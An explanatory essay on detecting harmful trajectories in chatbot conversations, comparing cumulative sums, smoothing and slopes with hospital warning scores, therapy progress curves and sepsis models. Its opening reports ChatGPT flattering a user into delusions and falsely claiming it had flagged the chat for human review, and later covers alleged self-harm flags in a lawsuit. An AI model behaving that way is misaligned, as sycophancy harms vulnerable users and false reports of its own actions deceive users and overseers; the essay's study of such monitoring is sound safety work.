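In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new form of mathematics. The conversation started with a question about pi, and 36 messages later, according to Toronto Life, ChatGPT told him that he had "pierced the veil". Over nearly a month, it also convinced him that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. It urged him to warn the National Security Agency. Fortune (2025) reports that the experience left him shaken and afraid that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

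Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words. Adler (2025) describes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* how Brooks told ChatGPT to report itself after realising that the discoveries were worthless. ChatGPT replied that it had marked the conversation for human review as a serious incident. It could not do this, nor could it tell whether the conversation had triggered any automatic check. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and later sent a general message about chatbot errors.

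OpenAI already had tools that could have detected the problem. Earlier that year, it had studied emotional reliance on ChatGPT with the MIT Media Lab (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025) and publicly released the automatic classifiers from that work. Adler ran some of them on the Brooks transcripts. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique (TechCrunch, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, 2025). Adler concluded that "the concerning signs were there" (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*). OpenAI had called the work with MIT a first step and had not committed to using the classifiers.

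Even a crude count of detections over the last fifty messages would have been close to its maximum. The situation resembles a hospital ward where the equipment works but nobody fills in the chart. It is less clear that such a count would have distinguished Brooks from other users. Adler tested one conversation that he already knew had gone wrong, and the published results don't include how often the same classifiers flag messages in ordinary conversations. The 85% rate of unwavering agreement in Brooks's conversation would be alarming if the everyday rate were 20%, but if it were 70%, OpenAI would have had thousands of conversations that looked much like this one. A signal present in nine out of ten messages also has almost no room to rise, so it can show that a conversation is bad but can hardly show that it is getting worse.

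### Readings without agreed units

Most conversational signals are judgements by a person or a language model, which makes them harder to compare than a pulse. Two nurses who count the same pulse should get nearly the same number, 110 beats a minute means the same in every hospital, and everyone knows roughly what a healthy adult's pulse is. Human raters often disagree about conversational signals, and a 7 from one model need not equal a 7 from another. *DelusionEval* used an OpenAI model with the rating instructions and cut-offs that Moore and colleagues had chosen for a Google model. The OpenAI model may score the same text higher, so a score at the cut-off may not mean the same thing for both models.

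Akpinar and colleagues' results show how much measurements can depend on the detector. They ran four detectors on the same two sets of replies, looking for the same eight behaviours. The table gives the share of replies in which each detector found at least one of these behaviours.

| Detector | WildChat | DelusionEval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| Small neural network | 3.8% | 32.7% |
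| Language model alone | 0.4% | 21.5% |
| Two-stage detector | 1.5% | 14.9% |

All four detectors find far more of these behaviours in the harmed users' conversations than in everyday ones, but a reading of 15% would be low on one detector and typical on another. Two of the figures for WildChat also look wrong. The two-stage detector counts only what the language model confirms, so it should not find more than the language model alone, yet it found almost four times as much. Akpinar and colleagues may have swapped the two numbers. If so, the two-stage detector finds these behaviours about 37 times as often in the harmed users' conversations as in everyday ones, rather than ten.

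Hospital monitoring also relies on judgement, though to a lesser degree, as with the consciousness item in NEWS2 or a nurse's worry. Some features of a conversation are easy to measure and may be informative, such as the number of messages, the hours spent and the time of night. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Landymore reports that OpenAI has added a reminder for people who have been chatting for a long time. But length has no obvious normal range either, because someone debugging a program or drafting a novel may also send hundreds of messages in a day.

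### Where normal ranges could come from

The first requirement is a large sample of ordinary conversations, all rated by the same detector. WildChat comes closest so far, but its users talked to models that are now several generations old, and Akpinar and colleagues rated only about 10,000 of its replies, all in English. Different products would also need different ranges, much as patients with chronic lung disease need a second oxygen scale. A companion app such as Replika may need its own. When Akpinar and colleagues tried their detectors on excerpts from Replika, the language model flagged claims of having a physical body in 26.7% of replies, and most of those replies contained role-play stage directions, such as a hug between asterisks.

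Flattery could be both common and harmful, so knowing how often it occurs would not be enough to judge its risk. Hospital records show which patients with a given breathing rate later had a cardiac arrest. To get comparable data for conversations, researchers would have to follow users over time and assess their health independently of what they typed. Akpinar and colleagues call this the most important next step for their detectors.

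AI companies hold most of the relevant data. In 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users show signs of a mental health crisis. Georgetown Law (2025) objects that the company did not describe its method in detail or promise regular updates, and that it warned that later figures might not be comparable. A normal range is of little use if it shifts with every release. Adler, quoted in an article from Santa Clara University, also warns that companies are more inclined to release results that reflect well on them. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Those cases would be especially valuable because the 19 logs contain none.

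Whoever sets the ranges will also have to keep the detector stable. A practical method would be to keep a fixed set of conversations with agreed ratings and rate them again whenever the underlying language model changes, as a laboratory checks its instruments against a reference sample.

A user's own history could serve as a baseline in the meantime. A sudden change in how someone writes, or in how the system answers them, might be informative even if nobody knows what is normal for other people. This would work best for people with a long record of ordinary use, and would be harder with a new user or if the monitor could see only the current conversation. In Brooks's case, the discussion of pi would have provided fewer than 36 messages for a baseline.

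## Methods for turning single readings into a trajectory

A nurse on a ward judges the trend by looking at the patient's chart. A company with millions of conversations has nobody to review each one this way, so its software has to turn the sequence of readings into a number. *G* represents this step in the earlier definition of accumulated risk.

Suppose a monitor rates eight turns at 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and raises an alert at 0.6. A person would see a steady rise in these scores, but the monitor would raise no alert because no single turn reaches the threshold.

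### Six methods on the same eight turns

In the formulas below, *x*ₜ is the reading at turn *t*. Smoothing starts from the first reading and the cumulative sum starts from 0.

| Method | Formula | Value at turn 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest value | *x*ₜ | 0.50 |
| Maximum so far | *M*ₜ = max(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ) | 0.50 |
| Slope | *b* = Σ(*i* − mean *i*)(*x*ᵢ − mean *x*) / Σ(*i* − mean *i*)², over turns *i* | 0.048 per turn |
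| Exponential smoothing | *s*ₜ = *αx*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*s*ₜ₋₁, with *α* = 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Slower de-escalation | as smoothing, but with *α* = 0.1 when *x*ₜ is below *s*ₜ₋₁ | 0.42 |
| Cumulative sum | *C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*), with *k* = 0.25 | 0.90 |

Only the cumulative sum raises an alert. It adds up each reading's difference from a reference level *k*, but never falls below zero. The first two turns leave it at 0. The next five add 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.25, so it reaches 0.65 at turn 7. Factories have long used this method to detect small, lasting faults in production.

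Exponential smoothing could never have raised an alert here, because a smoothed value is a weighted average of the readings and can't exceed the highest of them. With *α* at 0.3, the weight of an old reading roughly halves every two turns. Smoothing reduces the effect of stray readings, so one mistaken 0.9 in a calm conversation moves the smoothed value only 30% of the way towards it. But it also delays the response to a real change.

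Taking the maximum rates a conversation by its highest reading so far. This suits a rare and serious signal, such as a statement of suicidal intent, which should still count after the user moves on to asking for a recipe. But a conversation that recovers permanently keeps its worst rating.

The slope needs its own threshold because it measures the change in risk per turn rather than the risk itself. Alternatively, the monitor can extend the fitted line, which in this case would reach 0.6 at about turn 10. A conversation that stays at 0.55 has a slope of zero, so a monitor would need to use the slope together with a measure of current risk.

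Slower de-escalation only makes a difference once the readings fall. If two calm turns of 0.1 follow the eight, ordinary smoothing drops from 0.42 to 0.25, while the slower version drops only to 0.36. The reason to use it is that a calm turn is weak evidence that the danger has passed, since people may just have changed the subject. But it also keeps someone who has recovered under watch for longer. The cumulative sum falls slowly too, and would still be at 0.60 after the same two calm turns.

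### How length alone can trigger an alert

A serious weakness of the cumulative sum is that it can trigger an alert when nothing in the conversation has changed. A harmless conversation that stays at 0.3 adds 0.05 every turn and reaches the threshold of 0.6 after 12 turns. In general, a steady reading *x* above the reference *k* triggers an alert after 0.6/(*x* − *k*) turns. Even a reading of 0.26 would do so after 60 turns, and many ordinary conversations run longer than that.

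Raising the reference to 0.35 would stop the alert for this harmless conversation but delay the alert for the rising one. The rising conversation's sum would be only 0.40 at turn 8, and if its readings then stayed at 0.5, the alert would come at turn 10 instead of turn 7. Quality engineers usually set the reference about halfway between the normal level and the level they want to catch, but conversations don't yet have a known normal level.

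A conversation whose readings average below the reference will still trigger an alert eventually if the readings fluctuate enough and the conversation is long enough, because several high readings will occur close together. Using the maximum reading has the same problem. Engineers therefore report the average number of readings a properly working process produces before a false alarm. Developers of conversation monitors could report the same figure in turns.

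One possible repair is to let the sum leak, for example by keeping only 90% of the old total at each turn:

*C*ₜ = max(0, 0.9*C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

With *k* at 0.25 again, the steady conversation at 0.3 now levels off at 0.5 and never triggers an alert. The rising conversation reaches 0.58 at turn 7 and 0.77 at turn 8, so its alert comes only one turn later than before. This works well partly because the example is tidy. A conversation that stayed at 0.32 would still trigger an alert after 19 turns.

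A monitor may also need to account for conversation length, since the *DelusionEval* tests suggest that long histories weaken a system's safeguards. That may justify somewhat more caution in very long conversations, but it hardly justifies an alert after 12 uneventful turns.

### Do trends improve accuracy on hospital wards?

The largest test of this idea covered 269,999 admissions to five hospitals. In *The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration*, Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson (2016) fitted models to 60% of the data to predict cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death, and tested them on the other 40%. Adding trends to a model with only the current vital signs raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.78. The gain was largest for systolic blood pressure, at 0.05.

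On average, adding a vital sign's slope raised the AUROC by 0.013 and adding its lowest value raised it by 0.012, but adding the change from the previous reading lowered it by 0.002.

Measurement error is a likely reason. Suppose each rating in the eight-turn example has a typical error of 0.1, independent of the others. The difference between two successive ratings has a typical error of 0.14, which is larger than any real step in the conversation. The slope over all eight turns has an error of about 0.015, a third of the slope itself. But the slope over just the last four turns is 0.04 with an error of 0.045, which would make it almost useless. A monitor that reacts to the latest jump therefore reacts mostly to noise, and one that uses slopes needs a fair number of turns.

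*Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* (Gonem, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) presents the 38-input score mentioned earlier, using the records of 31,590 admissions of respiratory patients in Nottingham. Some inputs are current readings. Others describe the recent past, such as the average and spread of the last three to five readings, or whether an abnormal sign is improving or worsening. For death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours, the score's AUROC was 0.906, against 0.857 for NEWS2. For any deterioration that required a change of treatment within four hours, the figures were 0.877 and 0.829.

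The new score would mostly reduce false alarms. When predicting death or intensive care, a NEWS2 threshold of 5 gave a false alarm for 16.5% of all sets of observations, compared with 11.1% for the new score at about the same sensitivity. The new score found few extra cases. When Gonem and colleagues matched the two scores on specificity instead, the new one caught 12 of 347 deteriorations that NEWS2 missed, and missed 4 that NEWS2 caught.

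It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from trends, because the new score also uses finer current readings, including six levels of extra oxygen. The study also relied on past records from one group of hospitals.

In the model for deterioration within four hours, a fast pulse counts for less if the patient's recent average was also fast. A conversation monitor could use recent history as a personal baseline in the same way. Gonem and colleagues left out the first two sets of observations from every admission, partly because some of their trend measures need at least three. Trend measures would likewise come too late in a conversation that escalates early.

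There is less clinical evidence on trends than one might expect, given that nurses look at them every day. *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality*, a study of 11,331 ward patients at three centres, notes that nearly all research on warning scores has used a single set of values per patient. Trends probably improve accuracy modestly, and nobody has shown that the same methods help as much for conversations.

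### A comparison on simulated patients

*Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of handling history in a system that monitors surgical patients. A language model generated the patients' hourly observations, and the researchers added random disturbances to make them less smooth.

Each hour, fixed rules turn the observations into three numbers between 0 and 1. Stability, *S*, falls with low blood pressure, low oxygen saturation, fast breathing or fever. Urgency, *U*, rises with the same four signs. The control margin, *C*, falls if the patient becomes confused or passes little urine. The system then calculates an "escalation pressure":

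*E* = 0.4(1 − *S*) + 0.4*U* + 0.2(1 − *C*)

Care continues as before when the score is below 0.4. The system prompts closer monitoring from 0.4 up to 0.6, and escalates at 0.6 or above. The language model only writes the accompanying notes and has no part in these decisions, despite what the paper's title suggests.

Without memory, *E* is just an aggregate score. When the researchers' weights are multiplied out, low blood pressure adds 0.28, low oxygen 0.24, fast breathing 0.16, fever 0.12, and confusion and low urine output 0.08 each. No two of these signs together are enough to escalate.

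The version without memory uses each hour's *S*, *U* and *C* as they are. The second version smooths them with *α* at 0.3. The third, which the researchers prefer, adds momentum. If *r* is the new value of *S*, *U* or *C* and *z* is the remembered one, the update is:

- *ẑ*ₜ = *α*ₜ*r*ₜ + (1 − *α*ₜ)*z*ₜ₋₁
- *v*ₜ = 0.6(*ẑ*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁) + 0.4*v*ₜ₋₁
- *z*ₜ = *ẑ*ₜ + *v*ₜ, kept between 0 and 1

Here *v* is a velocity, which carries a change into the next hour. To make the system respond faster to declines than to improvements, the researchers set *α*ₜ to 0.4 if any of the three new values is lower than its remembered value, and to 0.15 otherwise.

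The method is meant to resist premature reassurance, but this rule, as published, appears to contain a mistake that can have the opposite effect. It applies the fast rate not only when stability or control margin falls, but also when urgency falls, which is an improvement. For example, a patient who has had low blood pressure and low oxygen for many hours might have an *S* of 0.4, a *U* of 0.7 and an *E* of 0.52. If every sign then returns to normal, *E* falls to 0.19 within one hour. It would fall only to 0.36 under simple smoothing, and to 0.40 with the slow rate that the researchers seem to have intended for improvements.

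In the results below, the largest jump is the biggest change in *E* from one hour to the next, and the lead time is how long *E* had been above 0.3 before the system escalated. Both are averages.

| Method | Largest jump | Lead time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.382 | 2.50 |
| Momentum | 0.223 | 2.33 |
| Simple smoothing | 0.126 | 2.00 |

Simple smoothing had the smallest jumps, although Subaharan and colleagues present the momentum method as the best balance. The order of jump sizes follows from the equations. When a steady patient changes suddenly, simple smoothing moves 30% of the way to the new value in the first hour, the momentum method moves 64% (0.4, plus 0.6 times 0.4), and the method without memory moves all the way. The measured jumps were close to this, at 33% of the jump without memory for simple smoothing and 58% for the momentum method.

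The lead times don't support the idea that memory gives earlier notice either. They were longest without memory, although they also varied most without it. These averages come from very few cases. The researchers don't state how many patients they simulated, but the lead times for two of the methods match what six whole-hour values would give. They also limit their conclusion to how readable the trajectory is, not whether the system escalated the right patients.

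A conversation monitor could easily contain the same mistake, because a rise in some signals, such as hopelessness, is bad, while a rise in others, such as how often the system discourages self-harm, is good. Designers should make a rise mean the same thing for every signal before they apply any rule that treats rises and falls differently.

### Comparing a conversation with similar ones

All the methods so far compare a case with a fixed level or with its own past, but none compares it with how such a case normally develops. *Nurses’ experiences with continuous vital sign monitoring on the general surgical ward* reports that some nurses had trouble judging trends because they did not know what a normal one looked like.

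Psychotherapists can turn single readings into a trajectory with an expected-progress curve. Before each session, the client answers the OQ-45, a questionnaire of 45 questions about symptoms, relationships, work and quality of life. The total runs from 0 to 180, and higher scores are worse. Software compares the client's total with those that clients with similar starting scores had at the same stage of therapy, and warns the therapist if this client is doing much worse.

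The team built the curves from the records of 11,492 clients (Lambert, 2007, *Presidential address*). They sorted the clients by first score into 50 groups of at least 220 and fitted a typical course of recovery for each group. Improvement is fast at first and then slows. A client whose score is among the worst 15% for that group and session gets a yellow warning, or a red one if the score is among the worst 10%. Either colour means the client is "not on track". Once the team knew how distressed clients were at the start and how they had responded so far, adding diagnosis, age or sex hardly improved the predictions.

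The threshold therefore moves with time. If a client starts at 90 and stays there, the software will eventually give a warning, because similar clients would have improved by then.

The curves are much better than therapists at identifying clients who deteriorate. In one study, 40 therapists predicted outcomes for 550 clients over three weeks. They knew that about 8% of clients usually deteriorate, but predicted it for only three. They were right about one of the three, and 39 other clients also deteriorated. The curves identified 77% of those who deteriorated. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005) reports that the method identified 85% by the third session and all of them by the end of therapy.

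But the warnings are often wrong. Lambert puts their sensitivity at about 88% and their positive predictive value at about 20%. If 8% of clients deteriorate, this implies that roughly 35% of all clients get a warning at some point, far more than the 15% the yellow limit might suggest, probably because each session is another chance to cross it. Lambert also acknowledges some circularity, since the same questionnaire supplies both the prediction and the outcome. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reports that therapists who receive such warnings get slightly better results on average.

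For conversations, an expected curve could remove much of the length problem. If *m*ₜ is the average reading at turn *t* in similar harmless conversations, the monitor could accumulate only the excess over it:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m*ₜ − *k*)

The reference *k* is now just a small margin. If debugging conversations normally score 0.3 throughout, a new one that also stays at 0.3 adds nothing to the sum, however long it lasts.

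Deciding which conversations are similar is difficult because the first turns of a conversation, unlike a therapy client's first score, usually aren't informative. Brooks began with a question about pi, and the woman in the invented example began by mentioning trouble sleeping. The monitor might have to wait for the topic to emerge, or match conversations by product and user history instead.

People who stay also differ from people who leave. Lambert notes that therapy clients tend to stop around the time they improve, so the late part of a curve comes mainly from those who took longer. Similarly, the conversations that reach turn 500 may come disproportionately from users who have grown attached to the system. If their readings set the norm for turn 500, a worrying conversation could look average. Checking that the comparison conversations were harmless would help, but the check would have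 to be independent of the same ratings.

Text may provide some of what the questionnaire measures. Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration*, transcribed 751 therapy sessions with 94 clients and had a language model rate each utterance from very negative to very positive. Average session ratings differed between clients whom the OQ-45 software had flagged as at risk and those it hadn't. Single ratings were unreliable. In the paper's printed sample, the model gave a negative rating to a client's remark that recent sessions had been eye-opening. Faust and colleagues expect averaging over a session to reduce the effect of such errors, and a slope is preferable to a single change for the same reason. These clients were talking to a therapist about how they felt, though, and people who use a chatbot for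 homework or code reveal much less.

### The counts alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Figures from one lawsuit show how readings may change over months. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The figures below come from the *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, and are allegations, not court findings. OpenAI initially expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Families were still pursuing cases over such deaths in a San Francisco court in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

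The lawyers allege that OpenAI's automatic checks flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. They also allege that the number flagged each week rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025.

They give no figures for the weeks in between. Suppose the count rose steadily from 2.5 to 20 over the 19 weeks from the start of December. A cumulative sum with a reference of 5 flagged messages a week and a threshold of 20 would then have raised an alert in the tenth week, in early February. A limit of 15 flagged messages in one week would have raised one in early March. These settings are invented, and it is easy to choose ones that work when the outcome is known. A fair test would also count how many other users they flag, including novelists and crisis-line volunteers.

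The steady rise is also only a guess. It would produce a little over 200 flagged messages in total, well short of 377. Either the count rose early, or it went far beyond 20 at the end, or the weekly and total figures are counts of different things.

Whether the monitor tracks the number of flagged messages or their share of all messages matters at least as much as the method. The lawyers also allege that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If so, his total use and the flagged messages both grew very roughly tenfold, and a monitor that tracked the share could have shown little change while the weekly count rose steeply. For signs of suicide risk, the count seems the better choice, because a hundred messages about homework do not make one about wanting to die less serious. For flattery, the share may be more informative, because heavy use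 alone would push up the count.

The latest score would have been a poor guide to Adam's risk. The lawyers allege that an image he uploaded on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm risk. The maximum score would have been enough, since 23 of the 377 flagged messages allegedly scored above 90%. Even checking each message separately would have raised an alarm, if OpenAI had arranged for someone to respond.

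## How accurately clinical scores predict deterioration

Hospitals know which patients died or went to intensive care, so researchers can use their records to count how often a warning score was right. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) did this for six scores in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, using 362,926 admissions to seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. In 16,693 admissions (4.6%), the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care.

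### Six scores on the same patients

Three of the scores are sums that a nurse can do by hand: NEWS2, the original NEWS, and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The others are commercial scores that a computer calculates from the patient's record: eCART, the Rothman Index, and the Epic Deterioration Index. Epic's records software covered 48% of American acute hospital beds in 2022.

To compare the scores fairly, Edelson and colleagues set each score's threshold so that its sensitivity was as close as possible to that of a NEWS total of 5. The sensitivity and positive predictive value in the table are calculated over individual sets of observations, each counted as a true case if the patient deteriorated within 24 hours. The last two columns count whole admissions.

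| Score | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Admissions with an alert | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 52.2% | 17.3% | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 50.1% | 8.7% | 29.5% | 82.2% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 51.5% | 9.5% | 31.8% | 84.2% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 51.2% | 6.9% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 50.7% | 6.3% | 33.5% | 82.0% |
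| MEWS | 0.757 | 43.7% | 8.2% | 36.3% | 82.6% |

eCART was clearly the best. It would have raised alerts in 41,540 fewer admissions than NEWS and missed only 66 more deteriorations. Edelson and colleagues credit its method, gradient boosting, and its dozens of extra inputs. Two of the most important are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, which none of the other five scores uses.

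The Epic index, a proprietary machine-learned score, raised alerts in more admissions than NEWS and caught fewer deteriorations, even though NEWS is free and only adds up points. Epic had not published a peer-reviewed study of how it built and tested the index, so hospitals could not have learned this from the company.

Edelson and Churpek hold a patent on eCART, and Edelson also has a stake in AgileMD, the company that markets it, so they had a financial interest in this result. But their figure for the Epic index is in line with other research. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled seven studies of the index and got an AUROC of 0.79, although two-thirds of the patients came from the Yale comparison itself. The ranking is less certain. In two earlier studies, at the University of Michigan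 and Vanderbilt University, the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to the emergency team as deterioration, so if staff made some of those calls because they had seen a high Epic score, the calls counted as correct predictions by the index.

Accuracy also varied more between hospitals than between these two scores. The AUROC of NEWS ranged from 0.784 at one Yale hospital to 0.870 at another.

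The comparison's lead times are easy to misread. At a stricter threshold, matched to a NEWS total of 7, the median time from first alert to deterioration was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS, 1 for the Epic index and 0 for the Rothman Index. Edelson and colleagues counted every missed deterioration as a lead time of zero. The Rothman Index missed more than half of them at this threshold, so its median had to be zero however early its correct alerts came. At the lower threshold, a quarter of deteriorations came more than 110 hours after the first NEWS alert, and some of those alerts were probably about a different problem.

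### Why a good AUROC can come with mostly false alerts

Even with eCART, more than four in five alerts were false, because deterioration is rare at any given moment. The figures in the table imply that about 1.1% of observations were taken in the 24 hours before a deterioration. At that rate, NEWS2 gives about 55 correct alerts and 574 false ones for every 10,000 observations.

The AUROC stays high because it compares one true case with one harmless case at a time. With NEWS2, the harmless case ranks higher about 17% of the time. But there are 90 harmless cases for every true one, so on average about 15 of them rank above it. A modest gain in AUROC can therefore make a large difference to staff. eCART's AUROC is only 0.064 higher than NEWS2's, but its alerts are twice as likely to be right.

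AUROC can also rank two scores in the wrong order for a particular use, since it averages over thresholds that no hospital would choose. MEWS has a lower AUROC than the Epic index, but at the stricter threshold, where both had a specificity of about 98.5%, MEWS had the higher sensitivity (27.6% versus 24.2%).

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic also sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, and Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

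According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the two sets of figures differ mainly because the teams defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when.

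Such a model can flag a case correctly without adding to what staff already know. Of the 843 patients the model flagged correctly, 660 received antibiotics in time. The alert might have helped the other 183, or one in every 38 stays with an alert. The trade magazine Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed also got timely antibiotics.

### Do scores warn staff before they suspect a problem?

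In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this directly on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They measured the model's accuracy three times, each time excluding more of the later predictions. The last row of the table includes only predictions made before staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that they already suspected sepsis.

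| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff appeared to suspect sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Epic's sepsis model did no better than chance on predictions made before staff suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage, which means the inputs contain traces of the answer. If a doctor orders antibiotics because a patient seems septic, and the model uses that order to raise its score, the prediction only copies the doctor's judgement. Epic responded in Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals with other workflows had published good results for patients.

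The figure of 0.47 may somewhat understate the score's accuracy. The analysis used the highest score from each stay, and patients with sepsis typically met the criteria 5 hours after admission, which left little time for a high score, whereas patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours.

A better model can pass this kind of test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before staff appeared to suspect sepsis. When it correctly flagged a patient, its first alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first relevant order.

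These results were obtained under favourable conditions. Each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients. The evaluation excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because they began in the first hour, before the blood count that the model needs. A case counted as sepsis only if staff eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the data leave out any sepsis that staff never recognised.

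The standard definition of sepsis onset may be too late a target for prediction. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the standard definition, which many models are trained to predict. A model that predicted onset five hours ahead would still alert staff two hours after the clinicians' average choice.

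Nobody knows how much most warning scores add to what staff have already noticed. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge this about all six scores they studied. Staff also decide which patients to transfer to intensive care, so a score that predicts transfer may partly be predicting their decision, as in the study of nurses' worry.

Conversation monitors could have the same leak. Suppose a chatbot gives a helpline number whenever a user seems suicidal, and a monitor learns to associate helpline numbers with high risk. The monitor would look accurate on old transcripts, but it would flag only users whose risk the chatbot had already detected.

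### How faulty tests inflate accuracy

Gerry and colleagues reviewed 95 articles on warning scores and rated all of them at high risk of bias. Several common faults can make a score look more accurate than it is.

Researchers usually dealt with missing data by dropping incomplete records, which can make a score look more accurate than it is. Staff tend to measure patients more thoroughly when they are worried about them, so the incomplete records are not a random sample. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate. Seventy of them looked ill, all have complete records, and the score catches 56. The other 30 looked well, and the score would catch only 9 of them. Just 10 of these 30 have complete records, and the score catches 3 of those 10. The true sensitivity is 65 out of 100, or 65%. A researcher who drops the incomplete records gets 59 out of 80, or 74%, because this excludes most of the patients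 who looked well, whom the score usually misses.

A score's measured accuracy also depends on the outcome window, which is how long after a reading an event still counts. About half of the studies that tested a score on new patients counted events up to 30 days later or at any time during the stay. Gerry and colleagues object that a score can then do well by identifying people who are generally unwell, and recommend a window of a few days at most. A long window also counts some alerts as correct that a short one would count as false. With Epic's second sepsis model, staff would need to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 to find one who develops it at any later point in the stay.

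AUROC usually falls as the prediction window lengthens, because distant events are harder to predict. Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, report that NEWS has an AUROC of 0.88 in emergency departments for death within 24 hours, but 0.77 for death at any time in hospital. A short window can raise the AUROC because many of the patients who die within it are already visibly dying, so neither figure means much without its window.

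Repeated observations of the same patient cause a different problem. A patient who stays a week may have dozens, and treating each as a separate case makes the study seem to have far more evidence than it does. If researchers then split the observations at random into a training set and a test set, the same patient can end up in both, and the model may do well partly because it was trained on that patient's data. Most of the validation studies used only one set of observations per patient, usually the first. This avoids the problem but tests the score at admission, and a ward needs a score that works throughout the stay.

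Many sepsis researchers instead take each patient's highest score, which can greatly change how accurate a model appears. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's second model silently on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. When they used the highest score from each stay, the AUROC was 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for every true one. The AUROC averaged 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they judged each hour's prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

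Taking the highest score hides false alarms in several ways. Ten false alerts for one patient count as a single error. If a patient develops sepsis, false alerts from more than eight hours earlier don't count. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so they had less time to trigger a false alert.

The hourly figure of 0.62 comes from a demanding test that compares patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. The model therefore can't score higher just by assigning more risk early in a stay, when most sepsis appears. The hospitals also had not tuned the model. In the four health systems that had, the AUROC for individual predictions over 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85, still lower than the figures for whole stays.

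Finally, many scores have had little or no testing on patients from other hospitals. A new model always fits some quirks of the data it was built on, such as one hospital's habits in ordering tests, that do not recur elsewhere. Eight of the scores that Gerry and colleagues reviewed had no external test. A quarter of the external tests that did exist included fewer than 35 patients with the outcome, below the recommended minimum of 100.

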